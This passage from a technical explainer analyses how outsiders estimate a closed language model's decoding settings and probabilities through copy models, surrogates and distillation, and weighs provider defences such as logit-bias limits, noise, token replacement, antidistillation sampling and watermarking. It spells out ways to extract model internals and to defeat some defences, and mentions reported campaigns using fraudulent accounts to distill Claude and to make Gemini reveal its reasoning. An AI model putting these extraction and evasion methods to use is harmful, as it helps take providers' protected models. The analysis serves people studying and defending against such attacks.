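The simplest solution is to collect the text at known settings, ideally temperature 1 with no cut-off, so that the copy learns the model's internal probabilities. Another known temperature also works if the outsider corrects for it. For text collected at temperature 0.5, they take the square root of each of the copy's probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1, which turns 0.725, 0.181, 0.065 and 0.029 back into 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. This correction can't restore tokens that top-k or nucleus sampling removed, because the text contains no trace of them.

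If the interface lets users choose the settings, the outsider could measure the probabilities for any one prompt without a copy, by sending the prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. A copy is useful because it can estimate probabilities for prompts the outsider never sent. It could also serve as the reference for a finished product with unknown settings, if the product runs the same fine-tuned model.

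A second solution is to train on log probabilities that the service computed before decoding. The outsider replaces $p'_i$ in the loss with the returned inner probability $p_i$, so the loss is lowest when the copy matches the inner distribution. The outsider also gets several probabilities at each position instead of a single sampled token. However, if the service computes its log probabilities after decoding, the copy still learns the final distribution.

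An outsider might recover the missing scale by comparing the copy with a known base model. If the gap between A and B is 1.386 in the copy and 0.693 in the base model, the ratio of 2 suggests a temperature of 0.5, as long as fine-tuning did not change the gap between those tokens. The outsider could compare many pairs and look for the most common ratio. But chat tuning can also widen all the gaps, in which case the ratio reflects both tuning and temperature. This approach is untested and is only as reliable as the assumption about what the provider's training changed.

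### Five attempts to match a distribution

Several recent methods try to make a smaller model's output distribution resemble a closed model's. Two build surrogates, or stand-in models, for detecting machine-written text. *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the surrogate, while *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks up similar passages instead. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small surrogate to predict which of a large model's answers are unreliable. *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) copies a model's skill at chosen tasks. *Clone What You Can’t Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) trains the smaller model on logits instead of text.

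| Study | Models imitated | Material collected | What the results measure | Divergence from the original reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and others | 5,000 texts | Detection of machine-written text | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Eight commercial models in the main test | Public collection of GPT-4 answers | Detection; identifying the source model | No |
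| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Qwen3 32B | 1,000 selected answers to 100 prompts | Predicting which answers are correct | No |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fewer than 100 queries per task | Task scores | No |
| Gharami and colleagues | DistilGPT-2 | Logits from fewer than 10,000 queries | Quality of prediction; divergence | Yes |

Only one of the five papers reports the copy's divergence from the service, partly because an outsider can't easily measure it. An outsider can compute the copy's loss on new text from the service, but that loss is the sum of the service's entropy and the divergence. A loss of 0.90 could come from an imperfect copy of a service with an entropy of 0.82, or from a perfect copy of a service with an entropy of 0.90. Separating the two would require sampling the service many times at each position. Researchers can avoid this by using an open model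 as the target and computing its probabilities directly.

### Surrogates for detecting machine-written text

A detector that scores texts by their probability needs a surrogate model to estimate those probabilities when the suspected author is a closed model. Zeng and colleagues fine-tune Llama 2 7B on the target's answers with the standard language-modeling loss, computed only on the answer tokens. Most of their training text comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They train only a small set of added weights, which takes less than ten minutes on four GPUs.

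The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4's answers to medical questions, tuning raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98. About 2,000 training texts were enough to reach the best performance.

For this purpose, the final distribution is the right one for the surrogate to learn, because a detector uses the probability that the service will emit a text, which depends on the decoding settings. Zeng and colleagues tested on texts from services running at a temperature of 0.8, so the inner distribution would not have given the correct probabilities for them.

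The detection scores are weak evidence that the surrogate matches a particular model. A surrogate trained only on GPT-4's text scored 0.988 on Claude 3's medical answers, compared with 0.994 for one trained on Claude 3's own text. Zeng and colleagues conclude that closed models have similar distributions, but the detector may need only the patterns that chatbots share, such as their usual phrasing.

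Zeng and colleagues also prove that tuning brings the surrogate's detection score close to the target's, assuming that enough training makes the KL divergence small on almost every input. An outsider would want to establish exactly that. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge taking "quite a liberty" with this assumption.

Llama 2 also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, so its probability for a token may have no direct counterpart in GPT-4. A detector can still add up the log probabilities over a whole text, but an outsider who wants to use the temperature formula would have to compare the probabilities of words or longer strings.

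### Looking up similar passages

Wong and colleagues leave the surrogate's weights unchanged. They run it over a large collection of machine-written text and store its internal vector for each context, together with the token that came next. When the surrogate reads a new text, the method finds the stored contexts whose vectors are closest and turns their next tokens into a distribution, giving closer contexts more weight. It then mixes this with the surrogate's own prediction:

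$$\hat\pi = \lambda\,\pi_{\text{surrogate}} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{retrieved}}$$

The stored tokens come from sampled text, so the retrieved distribution approximates the final one. Even if the surrogate and retrieval were both perfect, their mixture would match neither the inner nor the final distribution. If the surrogate had the exact inner probabilities of the four-token model, retrieval gave the exact final probabilities at temperature 0.5, and $\lambda$ were 0.1, the mixture would give A a probability of 0.702 and B 0.188. The temperature formula would then return 0.95 instead of 0.5. With fixed weights, detection improved steadily as Wong and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1, so the mixture that best detected machine text relied mostly on the final distribution.

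They prove an upper limit on the total difference between the retrieved and true probabilities. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an effective number of neighbours $k_{\text{eff}}$, the part of the limit due to random sampling is

$$V\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2V/\delta)}{2k_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the limit fails. With 32,000 tokens, 1,024 neighbours and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 2,650. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the limit is true but says nothing about how close they are. Bringing it below 2 would take about 1.8 billion neighbours, while the whole stored collection has about 6 million entries. The researchers use the formula mainly as a guide for choosing the number of neighbours and the weights at each token, and it can serve that purpose even when the limit itself is loose.

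In their tests on eight commercial models, the method raised the average AUROC of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 0.893 to 0.954, and that of Binoculars, a stronger detector, from 0.974 to 0.990. In the same tests, the tuned surrogate from *DALD* raised Fast-DetectGPT to 0.923 but lowered Binoculars to 0.866. The Binoculars comparison also switched the underlying models from Falcon to Llama 2, so tuning may not be the only cause of the drop.

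Training the copy on the target model's own text didn't always give the best detection either. For detecting Claude 3 Opus, a collection of GPT-4 text gave an AUROC of 0.975, while a collection of Claude text gave 0.937. The Claude text may have come from a different version, and the collections may have differed in other ways. Still, the higher score from another company's text is some evidence that detection scores don't track how closely a copy matches its target.

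Wong and colleagues have better evidence that their surrogates capture something specific to each model. They built one for each of four models and attributed every test text to the model whose surrogate gave it the highest probability. This was right 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The correct surrogate was therefore usually closer to the model than the other three were, but the test doesn't measure how close.

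### When a stand-in outperforms the original

Cui and colleagues add a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the stand-in's answers from the target's. The stand-in is trained both to predict the target's tokens and to produce answers that the discriminator mistakes for the target's. The researchers take the discriminator's failure as a sign of close alignment. By the end of training, its confidence differed by only about 0.005 between the two sources. That could mean the answers were nearly alike, or that this discriminator couldn't detect the differences.

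Their training data doesn't represent any single distribution. For each prompt, they collect one answer at a temperature near zero and 14 at temperatures above 0.5, then keep the first answer and the nine others most similar to it. If the 14 answers came from the four-token model at temperature 1, seven of them would typically be A, as would the low-temperature answer. The selection would keep all eight As and only two other tokens. The stand-in would then learn a probability of about 0.8 for A, although the inner and final probabilities at temperature 1 are both 0.50.

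The selection suits the researchers' purpose, which is to teach the stand-in the target's most typical answers and then use it to judge whether a given answer is reliable. The stand-in's AUROC was 0.808 on GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The same small model reached 0.778 without any training on GPT-4's answers, so most of the performance didn't depend on copying GPT-4.

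The results for Llama 2 70B are clearer evidence that a stand-in can be useful without matching the original's probabilities. Cui and colleagues could read this model's own logits, and a reliability score based on them had an AUROC of 0.722. A closely related score from the 3-billion-parameter stand-in reached 0.802. A perfect copy would have the same logits as the original and should therefore score about as well, so the stand-in's higher score suggests that it was useful partly because it differed. The researchers argue that large models tend to be overconfident, and that a smaller one may better estimate how reliable their answers are.

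They also prove that a collection of sampled answers approaches the target's distribution as the collection grows. That result applies to the collection before selection, so it doesn't establish how well a model trained on the selected answers would match the target.

### Copying a skill with a few dozen queries

Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary text training suits chat models badly, because developers usually finish such models with reinforcement learning. Their method, LoRD, has the copy write two answers of its own to each prompt. After a training step guided by the original's answer, the method checks which of the two has become more probable. It treats that one as the better answer, $y^+$, and the other as the worse one, $y^-$. The main part of the loss is

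$$\ln\frac{P(y^-)}{P(y^+)}$$

and a second, bounded part favours the original's answer over $y^-$. The first part keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. It has no target value for that gap, so nothing in it makes the copy's preference as strong as the original's.

According to a proposition in the paper, ordinary training, training on returned probabilities and LoRD would all reproduce the original model's distribution if their losses fell to zero. But when ordinary training uses sampled text, the loss can't reach zero if the service sometimes answers A and sometimes B. The copy can't give both answers a probability of 1, so the loss can't fall below the entropy, which is 0.824 in the earlier example. The loss can reach zero only if the service always gives the same answer, as it does with greedy search, and then the copy learns only that answer.

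They also don't use the usual definition of fidelity. They divide the copy's task score by the original's, without comparing the two models' answers. The table gives this ratio for some of their results, where the original is GPT-3.5 Turbo and the copy is a Llama 3 8B model they trained. The translation rows show BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two rows show accuracy. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

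| Task | Queries | Original | Before training | Ordinary training | LoRD | LoRD as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 80% |
| German to English | 16 | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 82% |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 78% |
| PIQA | 64 | 0.828 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 95% |
| TruthfulQA | 64 | 0.414 | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.408 | 99% |

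"Fidelity" here is the copy's score divided by the original's. On TruthfulQA, the model already had a fidelity of 94% before it was trained on any of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs. A copy trained on the original's returned probabilities scored 0.463, or 112% of the original's score. No copy can agree with an original more than 100% of the time, so this ratio can't show whether the two models give the same answers, let alone the same probabilities.

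The translation results show a large gain from only 16 queries. Llama 3 is unlikely to have learned Czech from 16 examples. It probably could already translate and learned to give its answers in the expected form. A copy that starts with most of the skill needs few queries, so this result is little evidence of what it would take to reproduce thousands of probabilities.

### Training on the original's logits

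Gharami and colleagues train their copy on logits to match the inner distribution, which avoids the problem with sampled text. They first recover the original's last layer with the singular-value method, then freeze it and train the rest of the copy. The loss is mainly the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The researchers choose the training temperature and apply it to both models' logits, so it doesn't hide the scale of the original's logits.

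The method assumes an interface that returns unrounded logits for more tokens than the model's hidden state has entries. For DistilGPT-2, that means at least 769 tokens per position, compared with OpenAI's maximum of 20. DistilGPT-2 is also a very small target, with about 81 million parameters.

The copy of the same size had a perplexity 7.3% higher than the original's. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Two models that make different predictions can have similar perplexities, just as they can have similar task scores. The original's perplexity was 1,826, which is very high for a working language model and makes the test hard to interpret.

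The study reports a KL divergence of 15.66 between the original and this copy, and describes it as low. A copy that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 per token in natural logarithms, so if 15.66 is a per-token average in the same units, this copy is worse than that. The figure may instead be a sum over many tokens. Over 128 tokens, for example, the average would be 0.12 per token, about the same error as mistaking the four-token model's final distribution at temperature 0.5 for its inner one.

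Gharami and colleagues also compared the two models' probabilities for individual tokens and found a spread of 0.053 around perfect agreement. Errors of 0.05 in opposite directions would turn A's probability of 0.50 into 0.55 and B's 0.25 into 0.20. The temperature formula would then give 0.73 instead of 0.5. Even this copy, trained on the right distribution with far more information than current services return, may not be accurate enough to estimate temperature.

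### What laboratories reported in 2026

Developers have described much larger attempts to train on their models' outputs, a practice they call distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said the companies were seeking abilities such as reasoning, coding and tool use. In the same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

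These are the companies' own accounts of how others used their services. They show that the companies consider text alone valuable enough to protect, but they concern abilities, not token probabilities. They also describe far more data than the academic experiments used. If each exchange with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, more than 100 times the largest training set in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. That study found that copies gain little outside the tasks they train on, but this may not hold for campaigns of this size.

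Training on more text would bring a copy closer to the final distribution, but not to the internal one. A company that wants a better product also has little reason to match either. It can keep only the best answers, combine text from several models and then do its own reinforcement learning. Each step could improve the product while moving its probabilities further from those of the model it learned from.

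## What can a provider do against each route, and what does it cost?

A provider can close the direct route by returning fewer numbers, but this doesn't stop outsiders who use a public model or train a copy. Carlini and colleagues, who wanted to protect a model's last layer, give the fullest list of defences for the direct route. Copying that layer takes thousands of logits per prompt, but the decoding attack can work with two log probabilities, so most of these defences don't stop it.

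### Limiting what the interface returns

| Option | Weakness | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the logit bias | Temperature and top-k controls might leak logits too | Constrained generation, adapting a model without retraining it |
| Replace it with a block-list | Covers only some of the same uses | Making chosen tokens more likely |
| Forbid logit bias and log probabilities in one request | Makes recovery about ten times dearer but still possible | Seeing how a bias changes the probabilities |
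| Add noise to the logits | Weak noise gives weak protection | Accurate probabilities |
| Limit logit-bias queries per prompt | People can use several accounts | Some privacy, because the provider must track queries |
| Detect suspicious queries | Attackers have often evaded similar detectors | Access, for customers flagged by mistake |

Removing the logit bias is the simplest option. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this would work, since they knew of no other way to recover complete distributions. But customers use the bias to block unwanted words, force output into a fixed format, and adapt models they can't retrain.

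Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, measured what the last of these uses can achieve. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer training questions and recorded which tokens appeared in correct answers, giving extra weight to tokens to which the model had assigned low probability. From these records they calculated one fixed bias for each of about 128,000 tokens. Adding the biases at every step raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, which is only three more correct answers out of 45. These modest gains were on open models, and OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens per request would have ruled out the full set.

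A block-list lets customers ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues say it would prevent their attack, but this depends on how the interface calculates log probabilities. Suppose an outsider bans D in the four-token model. If the interface rescales the other probabilities before returning them, A rises from 0.50 to 0.556, which gives D's probability as 1 − 0.50/0.556 = 0.10. This is an untested deduction from the softmax. The provider can prevent this leak by calculating the returned probabilities before applying the block-list. Under greedy search, an outsider could still ban the top token to see the second, then ban both to see the third. This reveals the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their probabilities.

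Forbidding logit bias and log probabilities in the same request restricts customers less. Cohen and colleagues' method, for example, would still work, because it uses log probabilities to learn the biases and applies the biases only afterwards. OpenAI made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the output. Outsiders could still use the slower, text-only searches.

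A provider that adds noise to its outputs must add the same noise each time a customer repeats a prompt, or the customer could average it away. Carlini and colleagues found that adding more of this noise made the extracted layer less accurate but also made the outputs less useful. The small errors from storing a model in 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16 gave no protection. The attack found the width of LLaMA 7B with the same number of queries at all three precisions.

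Noise also gives limited protection against the decoding attack. If the noise typically shifts each logit by 0.1, it shifts the gap between A and B by about 0.14, and the temperature estimate is off by 20%. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce that error to about 2%.

A provider could limit logit-bias queries so that outsiders collect fewer logits per prompt than the model's width. It can't base the limit on that width, because the limit would then reveal it. To catch people who use several accounts, the provider would also have to pool every customer's queries, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk.

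A limit on ordinary queries would slow the decoding attack. With 500 samples of one prompt, the temperature estimate for A and B has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.01 for 10,000 samples. An outsider could regain that precision by taking 500 samples of each of 20 prompts.

Providers can also change the model itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two with a non-linear step between the parts, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the second part alone would need more than 10 billion weights. A less demanding change adds fake directions to the existing layer and fills them with random noise. They used this to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 entries wide instead of 768. Finlayson and colleagues point to architectures without a softmax bottleneck, but adopting one would require training a new model.

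These changes hide the model's width and last layer, but the interface still returns log probabilities for the top tokens. A provider that wants to keep its decoding settings secret has to withhold those values or return only the final ones, which already include the effect of temperature and so don't reveal it. Customers could still use the final values as rough confidence scores, although a low temperature would make the model look more confident than it is.

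### Replacing tokens at random

Naseh and colleagues propose a defence against the decoding attack that works even if the outsider knows the inner probabilities. With probability 0.1, the service replaces its chosen token with a random one. To limit the damage, it can choose the replacement from the most probable tokens. The table shows the attack's estimates under this defence and how the defence changes the perplexity of story continuations (lower is better).

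| True setting | Outsider's estimate | Perplexity without defence | Perplexity with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.789 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.925 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 1.071 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Nucleus threshold 0.7 | 0.786 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Nucleus threshold 0.8 | 0.904 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Nucleus threshold 0.9 | 0.986 | 26.4 | 28.6 |

All six estimates are 0.09 to 0.17 too high because the replacements flatten the output frequencies. At temperature 0.8, the rise in perplexity is smaller than the reported spread of either measurement. At temperature 0.7, perplexity rises by about 9%.

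Perplexity measured on stories probably understates the damage from replacing tokens. A 200-token answer would contain about 20 replacements. A different plausible word does little harm in a story, but a wrong digit or bracket can ruin a calculation or a program.

The estimates are also wrong only because the attack ignores the defence. Naseh and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about it, but a short calculation shows what such an attacker could do. If $p'_i$ is the final probability without the defence and $u_i$ is the probability that a replacement is token $i$, the outsider observes

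$$q_i = 0.9\,p'_i + 0.1\,u_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad p'_i = \frac{q_i - 0.1\,u_i}{0.9}$$

Suppose the four-token service runs at temperature 0.5 and chooses replacements evenly from all four tokens. A and B then appear with frequencies of 0.677 and 0.188 instead of 0.725 and 0.181, and the temperature formula gives 0.54. An outsider can recover the original frequencies by subtracting 0.025 from each and dividing by 0.9, and the formula then gives 0.5. This correction slightly magnifies sampling errors, so the outsider needs about 25% more queries for the same precision.

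The defence therefore depends on keeping the replacement rule secret, which may be difficult. Without the correction, A and B give a temperature of 0.54, A and C give 0.58, and A and D give 0.62. An outsider who saw these differences would know that something other than temperature had changed the output. They would learn more from a prompt with one obvious answer, because almost every token other than that answer would be a replacement. An outsider who suspected the rule could also run it on their own copy of the model and look for the temperature that reproduces the observed estimate. Changing the rule from prompt to prompt would make all this harder.

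Naseh and colleagues give no results for top-k with this defence. If replacements come only from the $k$ tokens that the service already allows, the number of distinct tokens doesn't change, so counting them still reveals $k$.

### When the outsider never asks for probabilities

Interface limits don't affect an outsider who uses a reference model, because the outsider needs only text from the service and gets the probabilities elsewhere. For example, a company that builds a writing assistant on GPT-4.1 can't control what OpenAI's own interface returns for that model.

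The provider can instead hide which model it uses. Telling the model not to reveal its name is unlikely to be enough, since the LLMmap test identified models correctly about 95% of the time despite hidden prompts. Preventing users from intercepting requests, as Cursor did, blocks one source of information but doesn't affect tests that compare text.

The provider's other option is to alter the model. Finlayson and colleagues show that a complete next-token distribution can identify its model even behind a hidden prompt, because each model's last layer allows a different set of outputs. They warn that a dishonest provider could evade this check with slight fine-tuning. But the probabilities might then stay so close to the original's that outsiders could still use the public model to estimate the temperature well. Protecting the decoding settings may therefore take a larger change than evading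 identification.

Doubling all the logits and the temperature would cost nothing and would halve the outsider's estimate, but a rival could still use that estimate to reproduce the text. To make the reference useless, the provider has to change some tokens' logits more than others. Fine-tuning on private data can do this, but it requires the data and computing power. A long hidden prompt about topics the user's text doesn't mention is easier to add, but the service has to process it with every request. How much of either would be enough is an open question.

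### Making answers harder to copy

A provider that sells text can't prevent customers from training on it, but it can try to make the text less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by adjusting the probabilities before the service picks a token. The provider keeps a small proxy model that stands in for the copier's model, and a set of test problems. The service then favours tokens that would make the proxy worse at those problems if it trained on them:

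$$p'_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ln p_i}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta_i\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ estimates how much training on token $i$ would increase the proxy's loss on the test problems, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The first term keeps the service from choosing tokens to which its own model assigns low probability.

Calculating every $\Delta_i$ directly would take a separate training step and a full round of testing for each token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by making a second version of the proxy, with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that increases its loss. If the shifted version gives a token a higher probability than the original, training on that token would tend to increase the proxy's loss. The difference between the two log probabilities, divided by the size of the shift, approximates $\Delta_i$ for all tokens at once.

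The service therefore has to run the proxy twice for every token. In the experiments, the proxy had 3 billion parameters and the model it protected had 7 billion, so the defence would have added roughly 85% to the computation. The same proxy would add a much smaller percentage for a large commercial model.

The protected model kept about 70% accuracy, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on its answers became less accurate than before training. Raising the temperature could harm the student as much, but only by lowering the protected model's own accuracy to 20%. The proxy was a Qwen model, so the provider did not need to know which model the copier would train.

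Accuracy doesn't measure how a defence affects people who read the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and loops of repeated tokens. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports correct answers after reasoning that was incoherent or mixed languages. Both papers propose cleaner versions. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead proposes rewriting the reasoning after the model has finished, so the defence can't make the model's own answer worse. Its tests covered student models with up to 32 billion parameters.

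A more serious problem is that copiers can continue training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen student on protected answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the protected model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the students trained at the two lower strengths nearly matched a student trained on unprotected answers and did better than one trained only with reinforcement learning. The damage lasted at the highest strength, but the protected model itself performed very poorly at that setting.

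The student had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models. Still, even the weakest setting lowered the performance of the provider's model by 10%, which Javaheri and colleagues think is already too much for a commercial service. They also found that replacing the full reasoning with a summary gave little protection once the copier added reinforcement learning. According to them, earlier studies tested defences without this later training, so good results from those studies may not hold once a copier adds it.

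The defence may work better against an outsider who wants the probabilities, because a copy trained on text learns the final distribution, which now includes the adjustments. Suppose the four-token service runs at temperature 1 and the defence doubles C's weight. The final probabilities become 0.435, 0.217, 0.261 and 0.087. Even an outsider who had the correct inner probabilities and applied the temperature formula to the final frequencies of A and C would calculate a temperature of 2.36 instead of 1. Reinforcement learning can restore a copy's ability to solve problems, but it doesn't train the copy to match the original's probabilities. This is again a deduction, since the experiments measured only accuracy.

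### Marking the output

Watermarking can help prove copying but doesn't prevent it. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the service makes the green ones slightly more likely. A copy trained on the text picks up the same preference. Suppose half of all tokens are green and a suspected copy chooses them 52% of the time over 10,000 independent predictions. An unrelated model would reach that share by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. With only 100 predictions, it would often reach 52% by chance.

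*TextSeal* (2026) trained students on reasoning marked with three different watermarks and found clear traces of all three in the students. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) notes that earlier work reported chances of a false match below one in $10^{30}$, even when the test prompts did not overlap with the training text. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the strength of detection depends on the size of the student model, the training method, and how much of the training text carried the watermark. A copier can therefore weaken the signal by mixing in enough other text.

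Copiers may also be able to remove the watermark. *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (2025) describes a way to train new student models that either lose the watermark or produce convincing forgeries of it. Forgery weakens the provider's evidence, because someone could make text from an unrelated model look as if it came from the watermarked one.

A watermark can also distort temperature estimates. If token A is green after a given prompt and token B is not, the ratio of their final probabilities differs from what temperature alone would give. But the set of green tokens changes with the preceding text, so an outsider who compares many prompts could average out part of the error.

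### The case for leaving access open

Customers can use the same log probabilities that reveal a provider's settings to check what they are paying for. Finlayson and colleagues prefer to see this as a feature that providers may want to keep. They suggest that customers collect complete distributions at two times and compare the logits and the set of outputs that the last layer allows.

| What has changed | Likely explanation |
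|---|---|
| Neither | No update |
| The logits only | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| The set of possible outputs, in a limited number of directions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| The set of possible outputs as a whole | Full fine-tuning |

In a test on training checkpoints of Pythia 70M, a small open model, an output from one checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint, not those just before or after it. Finlayson and colleagues did not develop a practical method for detecting LoRA updates.

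This check needs thousands of complete distributions, which the restrictions on logit bias have made much more expensive to collect. Customers can still compare samples of text or track the log probabilities of a few tokens, but they usually can't distinguish a new hidden prompt from a change to the model this way. A dishonest reseller could also return false log probabilities. If the temperature is known and sampling has no cut-off, a customer can detect some false values by comparing them with how often each token appears.

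Finlayson and colleagues argue that the harm to providers is small because knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the last layer or improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues also see no immediate practical consequences from stealing one layer, but they worry that later work could extract more. Neither argument covers decoding settings, which a rival could copy and use immediately.

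A provider could offer partial access by returning the log probability of each emitted token but refusing to combine it with a logit bias. Customers would keep a confidence score, the data that Cohen and colleagues' method learns from, and an easy way to notice changes in the model. Outsiders could also infer the provider's temperature and, less precisely, its nucleus threshold. A company that has spent heavily on tuning those settings may be unwilling to reveal them, while one that publishes them or lets customers choose them would lose very little.
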